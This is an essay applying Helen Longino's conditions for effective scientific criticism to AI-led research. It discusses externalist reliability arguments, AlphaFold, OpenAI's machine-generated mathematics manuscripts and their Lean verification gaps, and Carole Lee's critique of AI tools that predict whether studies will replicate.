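# Longino's conditions for transformative criticism and AI-led science

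## Longino's account of objectivity and its four conditions

The philosopher of science Helen Longino holds that scientific knowledge is a social achievement. A claim becomes knowledge by surviving effective criticism in a community organised to provide it. Her account, critical contextual empiricism, sets four conditions for effective criticism: recognised venues, uptake, public standards and tempered equality of intellectual authority. She developed these conditions for communities of human scientists, but AI systems now write research code, run experiments, draft papers and assess results, and a few companies control the strongest systems. Whether criticism can still be effective in such a science depends on what each condition requires and why Longino thought it necessary, and her reasons begin with a problem about evidence.

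### The gap between data and hypothesis

Longino's 2004 chapter *How Values Can Be Good for Science* starts from the problem of underdetermination, which is that data alone never determine which hypothesis scientists should accept. Pierre Duhem, the first philosopher of science to raise the problem, was thinking mainly of instruments. An astronomer who reports what she saw through a telescope assumes that it transmits light from the sky and does not create the image itself.

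Longino's version goes beyond instruments. Descriptions of data and statements of hypotheses differ in content, so no rule of logic leads from one to the other. Longino's 1996 essay *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science* gives the plainest case, in which the data are correlations and the hypothesis is a claim about causes. Similarly, particle physicists can check how often a detector gives a certain signal, but they need theory, including theory about the detector, to infer that particles produced it. For Longino, the connection between data and hypothesis has to come from a background assumption, which is a belief, often unstated, that makes a piece of data count as evidence for a hypothesis.

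In an example from Longino's 2004 chapter, researchers find that exposure to a hormone, or secretion of it, is correlated with some kind of behaviour. This correlation is evidence that the hormone causes the behaviour, Longino writes, only if one assumes that hormone secretions cause or regulate the processes in which they occur. They might instead be effects or by-products of those processes.

In an imaginary laboratory, animals with high levels of a certain hormone also fight more. A researcher who assumes that hormones regulate behaviour concludes that the hormone makes the animals fight. Her colleague, who thinks that behaviour alters body chemistry, concludes that fighting raises the hormone level. A third researcher suspects that crowded cages cause both, in which case neither causes the other. All three have the same data, and none has made a mistake in logic. More measurements of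 the same kind would not settle their disagreement.

They could inject the hormone and watch what happens. That would narrow the disagreement, but it would also bring in new assumptions, for instance that an injected dose acts as a natural secretion does. Researchers can test many such assumptions, so Longino does not treat them as arbitrary, but testing has to stop somewhere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* (2002, revised January 2025) describes the chain of justification on her account as eventually reaching assumptions for which no evidence is available.

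These background assumptions also let social values into science. Longino's case studies in *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990) included theories of human evolution and research on the effects of prenatal hormones, both of which feminists had criticised. In such research, beliefs about what hormones do are usually closely tied to beliefs about what men and women are like. If no mechanical procedure can remove background assumptions, then none can remove the values that come with them.

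*A Defense of Longino's Social Epistemology* (Wray 1999) places Longino between two older accounts of evidence, one that would have avoided this conclusion and one that would have made it much worse. The positivists, such as Rudolf Carnap and Carl Hempel, took the relation between evidence and hypothesis to be formal, like the validity of a deductive argument, which left no room for values. Longino objects that supporters of rival theories often cite the same data, which should not happen if evidence were so unequivocal. The holists, with Thomas Kuhn as her main target, held that theory shapes the observations themselves, so scientists cannot compare rival theories against a common set of facts. Longino replies that scientists committed to different theories do argue productively, and that one can state the data, the hypothesis and the assumption connecting them separately. This last claim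 matters because stating an assumption separately lets other people criticize it.

### Why objectivity belongs to communities

For Longino, critical interaction among scientists with different points of view keeps a theory from being merely the preference of the people who hold it. Personal honesty is not enough, because a scientist can keep every value she knows she has out of the laboratory and still rely on a belief so familiar that she does not recognize it as a belief. Somebody who does not share it is better placed to see it. In the 2004 chapter, Longino therefore defines justification more broadly, as both testing hypotheses against data and exposing the hypotheses, data, reasoning and background assumptions to criticism from a variety of perspectives. Much of the value of this criticism lies in making assumptions visible.

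This is why she treats objectivity as a property of communities. Rolin (2021) likewise separates norms to which individual scientists are accountable from norms for scientific communities, and counts Longino's four among the community norms. For the same reason, objectivity comes in degrees. Lee and Schunn (2011), in *Social Biases and Solutions for Procedural Objectivity*, read Longino as attributing degrees of objectivity to communities and their procedures, since a community can include more or fewer perspectives and respond to more or less of the criticism it receives. It would follow that a solitary researcher's results could all be correct but would not be objective until other people had the chance to criticize them.

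Philip Kitcher, a philosopher of science, thinks this account amounts to relativism. If knowledge is whatever survives discussion in some community, he argues, inquirers have no principled basis for judging between claims. Wray defends Longino on two grounds. First, Longino denies that a theory's fit with social interests decides whether it is acceptable. On her view, people choose their categories by convention, but once they have chosen, they do not get to decide which description is correct. Second, she still distinguishes knowledge from opinion, because a consensus in a badly organised community does not qualify as knowledge.

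The defence answers the charge that anything goes, but it leaves the underlying disagreement about truth. Kitcher insists that what is known must be true, while Longino is willing to call a representation knowledge if it agrees with observation and lets people carry on inquiry and succeed in practical projects. Kitcher wants a test of good belief that holds under any social arrangements, but Longino does not think there is a standpoint from which anyone could apply it.

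### What the four conditions require

Longino listed her conditions in 1990, restated them in 1996, and revised them in *The Fate of Knowledge* (2002). She calls criticism that meets them transformative, meaning that it can change what a community accepts, including its assumptions and standards. In 2004 she wrote that philosophers may finally settle on different conditions, but that something like these must be added to the rules about observation and reasoning.

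One of Longino's conditions is that scientists have somewhere to express criticism and spread it. She called these places avenues in 1990, publicly recognised forums for the criticism of evidence, methods, assumptions and reasoning by 1996, and venues from 2002. Journals and conferences are examples. She wants to prevent criticism from staying private, as when someone voices a doubt in a corridor and the author never hears it and later readers cannot find it. Peer review is the most familiar way of providing such criticism, and in a passage from the 1990 book that Lee and Schunn quote, Longino gives it a larger role than catching errors. Reviewers should bring another point of view to the phenomena, so that authors may come to think differently about their own observations.

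A venue for criticism can do a poor job of supplying a second point of view. Lee and Schunn surveyed the editors of 25 general philosophy journals, and 17 replied. Half said they gave some thought to choosing reviewers who disagreed with the author. About 63 per cent sometimes made decisions based on a single review. The sample is small, and philosophy is not an experimental science. Still, a single referee who shares the author's views can check the reasoning without supplying the second point of view that Longino wanted from referees.

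Uptake is the response to criticism, and Longino has always required more of a community than tolerating dissent. In her 1996 essay, the community's beliefs and theories must also change over time in response. The response may take the form of new data, better arguments or changed belief. In the current wording of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the evidence of uptake is a change in the distribution of belief across the community that is sensitive to the critical discussion. On that wording, no particular scientist needs to recant, and a shift that follows money or fashion would not count, even if it happened to end where the critics wanted.

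The condition guards against people who hear objections and carry on as before. Miller and Pinto, in *Epistemic Equality*, describe a researcher who presents a paper, meets serious criticism that he cannot answer, and then gives the same paper to a different audience without mentioning the criticism. Whole fields can behave similarly. The encyclopedia cites work by John Ioannidis and his collaborators, who found that scientists seldom try to replicate one another's results and that contradicted results persist in the literature.

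Critics must also take account of the replies they get, according to a passage from *The Fate of Knowledge* quoted by Hicks in *Pernicious diversity, neutrality, and right values*, and Longino faults creationists for failing to do so. Under the 2004 chapter, uptake doesn't require a community to drop an assumption merely because someone has shown that it lacks firm support. The community must drop it only if it conflicts with agreed data or with the community's own values, goals or other assumptions. Without such a conflict, scientists must still admit that things could be otherwise and be less confident.

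This is reasonable, but it makes uptake hard to observe from outside. A community that weighed an objection and kept its view can, for years, look like one that ignored it. Hicks encounters this problem with research that explains racial disparities by innate differences. Deciding whether its proponents have answered their critics takes time and specialist knowledge, and the proponents can then dispute the judges' choice of studies and their definition of uptake.

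Public standards are the openly stated aims, methods and assumptions by which a community judges criticism. The 2004 chapter lists goals of research, background assumptions, rules of method and ethical guidelines. According to the 1996 essay, these standards oblige members to attend to criticism that bears on the community's aims, and they limit which criticism members must attend to. The imaginary hormone laboratory must answer someone who objects to its control group, but not someone who finds the subject dull. Without public standards, researchers could declare success by a measure known only to themselves. Longino adds that anyone may make the evaluation, including people outside the community who do not share all of its standards.

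The standards are themselves open to criticism, and much of the 1996 essay shows how. Kuhn had listed five qualities scientists look for in a theory: accuracy, simplicity, consistency, breadth of scope and fruitfulness. Longino compares these with a list she gathered from feminist writing about science, which includes novelty, applicability to human needs and what she calls ontological heterogeneity, which a theory has when it gives equal standing to different kinds of entity. Only agreement with the data is on both lists. Simplicity is most commonly taken to favour the theory with fewer kinds of entity, so it conflicts with ontological heterogeneity. Longino doubts that any such quality is a mark of truth in every context.

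A critic of one standard has to appeal to others that everybody holds fixed for the moment. That may sound circular, but it is how people revise any set of rules that they are using at the time. (Lee and Schunn's worry is a different one, that reviewers can apply a perfectly good shared standard with a bias they do not notice.)

In 1990 and 1996, Longino called the fourth condition simply equality of intellectual authority, a name that later changed. It required consensus to come from critical dialogue that includes all relevant perspectives, not from political or economic power. Longino counted it as a violation that women and some racial minorities had been kept out of scientific training and careers. As a commercial example of what the condition is meant to prevent, Miller and Pinto cite tobacco companies' efforts to keep scientists from accepting the harms of smoking.

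An obvious objection to the word "equality" on its own is that a crank does not have the same authority on cosmology as a cosmologist. Alvin Goldman, an epistemologist, called the condition a substantive mistake and noted that Longino herself had added the phrase "among qualified practitioners" without explaining it. Wray thinks that critics like Goldman misunderstand Longino, and her 1996 essay supports Wray's reading. It says that the condition imposes duties of inclusion but does not give everyone, regardless of record or training, equal authority on every matter. So when "tempered equality" appeared in 2002, the new adjective mostly emphasized a qualification Longino had already made.

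Readers disagree about what should temper equality of intellectual authority. For Miller and Pinto, only intellectual capacity and relevant expertise qualify someone to take part, not social position or wealth. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, every perspective starts with a claim to contribute but can lose equal standing by failing to engage with criticism or respond to it. The two versions end up treating a crank the same way, but they differ over a newcomer without credentials. Miller and Pinto's version requires the newcomer to show expertise before taking part, while the encyclopedia's grants a hearing first and makes keeping it depend on how the newcomer handles criticism. The encyclopedia's version fits better with the duties of inclusion Longino described in 1996 and with the demand in *The Fate of Knowledge* that communities cultivate dissenting voices, although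 Hicks objects that it appears to extend the same welcome to racist scientists.

### Assumptions that everyone shares

A community could meet all four conditions and its members could still all be wrong. Suppose every researcher in a field assumes that hormones are causes. The journals are open, the standards are public, and newcomers get a hearing, but nobody asks whether the hormone might be an effect because nobody doubts that it is a cause. Longino sees a further danger. Good critical structures filter out the odd beliefs of individuals, so an assumption that survives may grow stronger because it seems to have withstood criticism that nobody made.

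Her remedy is criticism from other communities, so she separates two senses of justification. A claim is justified in the narrow sense when it has survived scrutiny from all the perspectives available within a community, and in the broad sense when it has survived scrutiny from all perspectives, inside and outside. A note to the chapter gives a more exact formula. Some content A, such as a theory, a model or a report of an observation, is acceptable in community C at time t if two things are true. First, data evident to C at t support A in light of reasoning and background assumptions that have survived criticism from as many perspectives as are available to C at t. Second, C's ways of conducting discussion satisfy the conditions for effective criticism.

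Acceptability is relative to a community C and a time t. What a community accepts today may not be acceptable to it next year, and no other community has to agree. Broad justification is never finished, because the people who could show that an assumption is not self-evident may live too far away or may not have been born. Longino concludes that background assumptions are only provisionally legitimate, however thoroughly they have been scrutinized so far.

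A fresh perspective can also come from people inside a field whose values differ from those of their colleagues. Longino's example is the work of feminists since the 1970s in physical anthropology and the study of primate behaviour, which was driven by values and improved the science. They pointed out new phenomena to their colleagues and drew new connections between known ones. By contrast, the encyclopedia describes the historian Evelyn Keller's argument that shared values made Barbara McClintock's proposals about genetic transposition, the movement of genes from one place to another, look implausible to other biologists before they had weighed them.

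Two research communities can criticise each other without either having to give up its approach. Behaviour geneticists and researchers who study the social environment divide up the possible causes of behaviour differently, so it makes little sense to ask which side fits the data better. Each side can also find regularities that the other cannot, and each accuses the other of being political. Longino would keep both approaches. But she does not think every disagreement can stay open. Engineers who estimate how fast the materials in a nuclear waste store will degrade must eventually settle on an answer, though they would be foolish to consider only one framework.

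Kevin Zollman's mathematical models suggest that too much communication can lead a scientific community to the wrong conclusion. He represented scientists as points in a network. The group had the best chance of agreeing on the correct hypothesis when each scientist was connected to only two neighbours, and a real chance of settling permanently on the wrong one when everyone was connected to everyone. Zollman blames dense communication for the early abandonment of the idea that bacteria cause stomach ulcers. Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner showed that Zollman's result about networks disappears if the network is larger or if one hypothesis is much more promising than its rival. The models also represent only whether scientists believe a hypothesis, so they leave out what Longino cares about most, objections to assumptions. Even so, they add a caution to her remedy, because a community that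 gives up a perspective early cannot draw on it for criticism later.

### Three roles for AI in science

How the four conditions apply to an AI system depends on its role. As a tool, it carries out a step that a scientist has chosen, such as writing the code for an analysis, and the scientist interprets the output. Much as with Duhem's telescope, users rely on assumptions about how it works. As a reviewer, it assesses research for a journal, a funder or a company, and its output becomes part of the criticism on which objectivity is supposed to rest. As an investigator, it picks hypotheses, tests them and draws conclusions. If Longino is right about the gap between data and hypothesis, any investigator needs background assumptions to bridge it, and somebody must be able to find those assumptions and object to them. "AI-led science" means research in which AI systems choose, carry out or assess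 a large share of the work, beyond helping with single steps. A system's owner is the company that controls its training, its weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) and access to it.

On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced, in *Research acceleration*, that by its own measurements it had reached an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks which would take a skilled person a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. Help Net Security reported the same month that more than half of the successful agent tasks of four to eight hours had still needed human intervention. Anthropic, in a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, said that its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. Anthropic's own models made those ratings, so AI was also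 used as a reviewer. AI use has gone furthest as a tool. *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) credits Claude with over 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged in May. In the newest large release, on 6 October, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by a model it has not released. Many come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and The Next Web reported OpenAI's warning that the results without such proofs could contain errors. Most of these numbers come from the companies that own the systems. In a small outside study, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 two unpublished research questions in machine learning. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results.

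There are four main views on what AI-produced results need to count as scientific knowledge. One is that a reliable process justifies belief in what it produces, whether or not anyone can criticise it. A second is that AI systems are tools and criticism is the job of human scientists. A third, more pessimistic view is that no one can answer for a result if no one can trace the steps an AI system took to reach it. The fourth is that AI systems can take part in criticism themselves by giving reasons and responding to objections.

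## The view that reliability makes criticism unnecessary

Externalism is the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, whether or not anyone can give reasons for it. Alvin Goldman gave the best-known version in 1979, when he argued that justified beliefs come from processes that tend to produce true ones. On his view, someone who sees a cup on a table is justified in believing it is there because her eyesight is reliable, even if she knows nothing about retinas and could not defend her eyesight to a sceptic.

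Philip Kitcher applied the idea to science in *The Advancement of Science* (1993). Under his External Standard, a change in a scientist's practice is rational if the process behind it succeeds at least as often as any other process human beings have used. Paul Humphreys, in *Extending Ourselves* (2004), applies a similar test to instruments. Users can trust an instrument if it yields a high proportion of accurate representations, even if they don't know how it works. *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science*, a paper about the protein-prediction system AlphaFold, notes that Humphreys could accept this because the people who build an instrument normally put established theory into it.

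An externalist can accept most of what Longino says about human scientists. John Stuart Mill, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists among the forerunners of the social view of science, wanted open discussion because human faculties are fallible. If fallibility is the reason for criticism, a less fallible process needs less criticism. Human science also already depends largely on trust. In the large physics experiments that the philosopher John Hardwig described, each specialist has to accept the other specialists' results, and no participant fully understands the evidence for the final measurement.

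Longino and the externalist would disagree even if they accepted the same figures. The externalist sees criticism as a way of raising the success rate, and thinks scientists can drop it once something else raises the rate further. Longino holds that exposure to criticism is part of what justification is. If an AI system were right more often than any human community, the externalist would doubt that social criticism could add anything except delay and the risk that a committee abandons a correct answer.

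### AlphaFold

AlphaFold, built by Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. By 2020 the main public archive held about 170,000 structures, most of them worked out by slow and costly laboratory methods such as X-ray crystallography. AlphaFold has since predicted more than 200 million. Biologists use its predictions even though they have no general theory of how proteins fold and nobody has managed to extract one from the system. In drug discovery, researchers take a predicted structure from the database, generate molecules to fit it, and test the molecules in a laboratory, usually without testing the structure itself. Two of AlphaFold's creators, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared in the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

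*The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* treats this as a puzzle of three claims that cannot all be true: (1) AlphaFold produces scientific knowledge; (2) an unconfirmed prediction is scientific knowledge only if it derives from principles that are themselves scientific knowledge; and (3) scientific knowledge must be accessible to at least some people. A thorough externalist would reject the second claim, but the paper defends it by comparison with a lottery. Someone who holds one ticket in a million knows the odds but does not know that the ticket will lose. Likewise, knowing how often AlphaFold is right does not amount to knowing the shape of a particular protein. The paper rejects the third claim instead, so scientific knowledge can rest on a principle that no person can access.

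The lottery argument is weaker than it looks, because crystallographers also make mistakes at some rate, and biologists still say they know the measured structures. An externalist can reply that all scientific knowledge carries some chance of error and that AlphaFold's is low.

The evidence that AlphaFold 2 predicts protein structures well comes mainly from CASP, a public contest held every two years since 1994. Its organisers hand out sequences whose structures laboratories have measured but not yet published, and independent assessors score the predictions. AlphaFold 2 finished far ahead of its rivals in 2020. Its reputation therefore rests on a venue and a public standard that scientists had spent a quarter of a century arguing about, which makes it hard to use as proof that criticism is unnecessary. The contest also covers only proteins whose structures laboratories could measure. Sceptics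 such as Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues still ask for experimental confirmation, and a prediction good enough for choosing candidate molecules may be too rough for other purposes.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

Mathematics should suit the externalist even better, because a computer can check a proof without any experiment. The 722 manuscripts that OpenAI posted on 6 October 2026 are the largest test so far. They form 372 families, each with a principal result and sometimes companion arguments or alternative proofs. They came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave an unreleased model roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. The manuscripts include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central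 open question about which computing problems are hard even to solve approximately.

Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported, based on the repository, that about 42 per cent of the main results have a proof in Lean. A company representative said about half were published without full verification, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. The two figures may be consistent, since OpenAI may count some results as verified by other means. Besides warning about the results without a Lean proof, the company called the manuscripts raw research data and promised to correct errors in new versions while keeping the old ones public.

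The first corrections came within a day, when OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error that had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two depended on (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). It also revised fourteen others. Fakti relays OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found the problems, but Infobae credits outside experts with finding the error behind the withdrawals.

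Outside checking since then has been patchy. In *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, Liu (2026) reports that his team's AI proof-checking system, OSVerify, found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints about central problems. OpenAI's internal review had missed all of these mistakes. Experts confirmed them, but the preprints' main conclusions survived revision. Liu helped build OSVerify, so he has an interest in its success, but the experts' confirmation is stronger evidence than his word alone.

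The broadest survey, Xie's *What the Machine Invented* (2026), covers 38 of the 372 families, which Xie chose because their problems are famous. It records what each manuscript claims. Xie read the manuscripts with AI assistance but did not certify the proofs or run the Lean files. Nobody seems to have published a count of the results that mathematicians have confirmed. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

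Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve. An externalist should want this even more than he does, because on Kitcher's standard a process earns trust through its success ratio, and outsiders cannot calculate that ratio from successes the owner selected.

### What a proof checker settles

Mathematicians write definitions, statements and proofs in Lean's formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks them. If the kernel accepts a proof and nobody has added an extra axiom, the formal statement follows from the axioms, regardless of the prover's reputation or whether anyone understands the proof.

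This allows some results that only an externalist could be comfortable with. On 20 November, as Liu recounts, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem about prime numbers. He released a Lean file, reportedly of about 17 million lines, and a short explanatory note. No one will read the whole file, but the hypothesis is short, so specialists can check that the file states it correctly and let computers check the proof. If the file passes independent checks, it would be perverse to withhold belief until somebody had followed the argument.

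However, the kernel checks only what is written in the formal language, while people care about the ordinary statement it is supposed to express. Xie's survey labels the headline result as formalised in 19 of its 38 families, two of them after only partial inspection. In five others, the Lean proof covers only a companion result. A reader who saw that a family "has a Lean proof" could easily be wrong about which theorem was proved.

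The same gap appears in a dispute over Yang–Mills theory, which underlies particle physics. In late October OpenAI announced a proof that the theory exists mathematically, and described this as part of a Millennium Prize problem, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a hostile post on a Columbia University mathematics site, objects that OpenAI has proved only "weak existence". Such a proof obtains the theory as a limit of approximations without establishing that it has the properties it should. The official description of the problem explicitly excludes proofs of weak existence alone. The post is one critic's reading, but if it is right, the proof could be correct and the announcement still misleading, and further checking in Lean would not reveal this.

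A Lean proof can also differ from the written proof it accompanies. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) demonstrate this in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* with an example from school algebra. The polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They wrote a proof of this fact that wrongly factorised the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)². (At x = 0 the polynomial equals 1, but this factorisation equals −1.) When they asked ChatGPT to turn their argument into Lean, it returned a correct proof based on the right factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and the kernel accepted it even though the written argument was wrong.

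Bastounis and colleagues also found mismatches between the written proof and the Lean code in OpenAI's September work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. One written lemma bounds the derivatives of a solution by using four extra derivatives of the input function. The closest Lean theorem needs five, so it proves less than the paper claims. The team takes no position on whether the written proof is correct. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI accepts that its models may have found two different proofs.

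Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithful translation is, in general, harder than deciding whether an arbitrary computer program will ever stop (the halting problem), which no algorithm can do. That rules out a perfect automatic translator, so some of the checking has to happen outside the checker. Specialists can still compare an individual statement with its translation, as the team did.

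Lean also cannot show that a theorem is new or worth proving. In July Alpöge used Claude to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous claim about when a system of polynomials can be inverted, and a proof checker confirmed it within a day. But Liu remarks that experts mostly care about the two-dimensional case, which is still open. All ten results that OpenAI released in August came with Lean certificates, but Lean does not check citations, and specialists told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

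### A track record is evidence too

Proof checking is unusual because the machine checks every step of every claim submitted to it. In most sciences, researchers can check only some of a system's claims and have to infer how good the rest are. Longino's argument about evidence applies directly to this inference, although it was not about AI. The system's past successes are data, and "the system is reliable on the next question" is a hypothesis. Connecting them requires the background assumption that the checked claims resemble the unchecked ones.

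Suppose an AI system predicts whether each of 1,000 compounds will damage the liver after ten years of use. The answer is known for 100 of them, because they are old drugs with decades of medical records, and the system is right about 95 of these. The company that owns it advertises 95 per cent reliability. The other 900 are new compounds, and the system is right about only 60 per cent of them. That adds 540 correct predictions to the 95, for an overall rate of 63.5 per cent. This may not be apparent at first from the 100 checked cases, because the score on them would be the same if the system were also right about 95 per cent of the new compounds.

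Better statistics would help only if the 100 drugs were a random sample. In that case, 95 successes would put the overall rate between about 89 and 98 per cent, which would rule out 63.5 per cent. But the 100 are the old drugs, which could be checked because they are old.

A toxicologist who works on new compounds looks at the results and suspects that the system does better on familiar chemistry. She sorts the 100 drugs into 88 with common structures and 12 with unusual ones. The system is right about all 88 but only 7 of the 12, or 58 per cent, and most of the new compounds have unusual structures. She has made an assumption visible, in Longino's sense, without collecting new data. Twelve cases are too few to settle the matter, but the same 100 results no longer support the advertised figure for those compounds.

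The externalist can answer that the toxicologist has merely measured reliability more carefully, and in a sense she has. But any belief comes from many types of process at once, each with its own success rate. Epistemologists call this the generality problem. A prediction about a new compound comes from a system that is right 95 per cent of the time on old drugs, 63.5 per cent overall and 60 per cent on new compounds. To say which figure justifies the prediction, someone has to decide which cases are relevantly alike, and Longino wants people with different points of view to criticise that kind of judgement.

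The externalist has a better reply. If human toxicologists would be right about only half of the 900, the system is still the best guide available, and by Kitcher's standard people should rely on it. That seems correct, since the example gives no reason to prefer the humans' guesses. It shows only that people who relied on the system without criticism would trust it far too much and prescribe on that basis.

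### Where the externalist case holds

The case for externalism is strongest in formal mathematics, once people agree on what the formal statement means. It is nearly as strong in weather forecasting, where every forecast for tomorrow is checked the next day, so an inflated claim of accuracy cannot last long. In both fields, new cases are checked much as old ones were, and people rarely dispute what counts as success. The case is almost as strong for AlphaFold's predictions about proteins that resemble those in the archive. It is weaker for proteins unlike any that laboratories have measured, because AlphaFold's success rate on them is an extrapolation.

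The argument weakens further where answers arrive late, as with the liver drugs, or where checkers can verify only the easy cases. It is weakest where the answers used to test a system depend on the assumption in dispute. If every researcher in a field believes that hormones cause aggression, they will mark an AI system's causal claims as right when those claims agree with their belief. A system trained on their papers could score 95 per cent on such a test by reproducing that belief, even if it were false.

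## The view that AI systems are tools for scientists to criticise

An AI system with a high success rate can still mislead people who use it for something its makers never tested. In *Critically Engaged Pragmatism*, Carole Lee (2026) argues that scientists should therefore criticise AI systems as they would any other method. Lee is one of the few philosophers to apply Longino's four conditions directly to AI.

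Lee writes about AI tools that score studies, code or authors for qualities such as rigour. One such tool predicts peer-review scores from features like word frequencies and formatting. Another, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, lists a conference paper's strengths and weaknesses and recommends whether to accept it. Journals have good reason to want this help, since submissions have outgrown the supply of reviewers and language models have made fake papers easy to write. Lee worries that scientists under this pressure will misread what the scores mean.

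### How a measure outgrows its purpose

Lee calls the mistake "inference by false ascent", an idea she takes from the philosophers Nancy Cartwright and Julian Reiss. People build a measure for one purpose, redescribe it as a measure of something more general, and then use it for other purposes that the general description seems to cover. The journal impact factor grew out of citation counts meant to help librarians decide which journals to buy. People later redescribed it as a measure of "scientific impact" and then used it to judge individual articles and their authors. But a journal's average can depend on a few heavily cited papers, so it is weak evidence about any one article.

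Lee's main example is a set of models that predict whether a study will replicate, meaning that repeating it with new data will give the same result. Yang, Wu and Uzzi (2020), in *Estimating the deep replicability of scientific findings using human and artificial intelligence*, trained the models on 96 psychology studies that other researchers had already tried to replicate. One model used a paper's prose, another used its reported statistics, and a third used both. On 317 further studies in psychology and economics, the models' accuracy ranged from 0.65 to 0.78. About 60 per cent of the training studies had failed to replicate, so predicting failure every time would have had an accuracy of about 0.6 on that set.

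It is unclear whether the models beat human forecasters. Lee cites a pooled accuracy of 0.52 for prediction markets, in which scientists bet on which studies will replicate. Kellogg Insight's *How AI Can Help Weed Out Faulty Scientific Research* (2020) gives the markets' accuracy as 71 to 85 per cent, and Yang and colleagues claimed only to match the markets.

Lee's objection would stand even if the models had won easily, because it concerns what they predict. The training studies came from a 2015 project by the Open Science Collaboration, which reported its results under several definitions of success:

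| What counts as a successful replication | Share of studies |
|---|---|
| The new result is statistically significant in the original direction | 36% |
| The replication team judges that the study replicated | 39% |
| The original effect size lies within the new study's 95% confidence interval | 47% |
| The old and new data together give a significant effect in the original direction | 68% |

Yang and colleagues used the replication teams' judgements. Lee found in the data that the teams had overwhelmingly said yes when the new result was significant in the original direction, so they seem to have applied the first definition.

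The definition matters. Suppose a study finds that a memory course raises test scores by 4 points, with a 95 per cent margin of error of about 3, and a smaller replication finds a gain of 3 points with a margin of about 4. The replication failed by the first definition, because its result is compatible with no effect. But weighting the two studies by their precision gives a gain of about 3.6 points with a margin of 2.4, which is stronger evidence for the course than the original study alone. Someone deciding whether to pay for the course should therefore be more confident in it after the replication.

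A model trained on the teams' verdicts learns to classify such cases as failures. If the 39 and 68 per cent figures cover the same studies, then even a model that predicted every verdict correctly would be wrong about what the combined evidence supports for at least 29 studies in every 100. Yet Yang and colleagues make the false ascent when they describe their model as predicting "replicability" in general and suggest that it could raise confidence in research findings.

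They also proposed more modest uses, such as choosing which studies to replicate by hand and giving authors feedback before submission. Lee's criticism has less force there, since an editor may want to know whether a repeat of the experiment would reach significance, and that is roughly what the model learned to predict.

It is also not obvious that pooling the original and new data gives the better measure of confidence. Lee herself imagines the replicators replying that journals prefer significant results, so original studies tend to exaggerate effects, and pooling brings that exaggeration back in. Both sides can accept the same data and the same facts about journals and still disagree about which measure to trust. This is another example of Longino's gap between data and hypothesis, where the hypothesis is that a study is credible.

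Newer evidence confirms that replication rates depend heavily on how success is defined. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports replications of 274 claims from 164 papers. Thirteen measures of success gave rates from 28.6 to 74.8 per cent, with the highest rate coming from pooled evidence. Analysts' own verdicts had a correlation of 0.98 with statistical significance, which supports Lee's reading of the older data.

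Yang and colleagues also chose this definition for a practical reason, which was that replication teams' verdicts were available for every study and so gave them more data. Even then, they had only 413 studies for training and testing combined. Molly Crockett and colleagues object in *The limitations of machine learning models for predicting scientific replicability* (2023) that such data sets are orders of magnitude smaller than those used to build models for far simpler tasks, and that a sample this small can inflate estimates of accuracy. Their letter responded to a 2023 follow-up by Yang's team, but Lee applies the point to the 2020 models. Testing on 317 separate studies partly protects against inflated estimates, but it doesn't show how the models would do on ordinary papers that nobody has chosen to replicate.

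### Lee's norm

Lee thinks externalists miss false ascent because they ask only how often a process is right. Pragmatists, in her sense, ask whether a tool is reliable for a particular purpose. She borrows an example from Reiss about measuring inflation. When beef gets more expensive, a household may switch to chicken. A cost-of-living index allows for the switch and measures how much more income the household needs to be as well off as before. A Laspeyres index tracks the price of the same basket over time. The cost-of-living index is better for adjusting Social Security benefits, and the Laspeyres index may be better for estimating basic living costs, so there is little point in asking which one measures "real" inflation.

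An externalist could reply that a model is always reliable at answering some particular question, and that nobody had shown the Yang models to be reliable at answering the second question. That is fair, but it doesn't explain how anyone would notice that the question had changed.

Lee draws on Longino's four conditions for effective criticism. She proposes a norm called Critically Engaged Pragmatism, under which scientific communities should vigorously scrutinise both the purposes of AI evaluation tools and their reliability for each purpose. Scientists would then treat a tool's score as a claim open to dispute, like any other, although Lee grants that closed commercial models limit this scrutiny.

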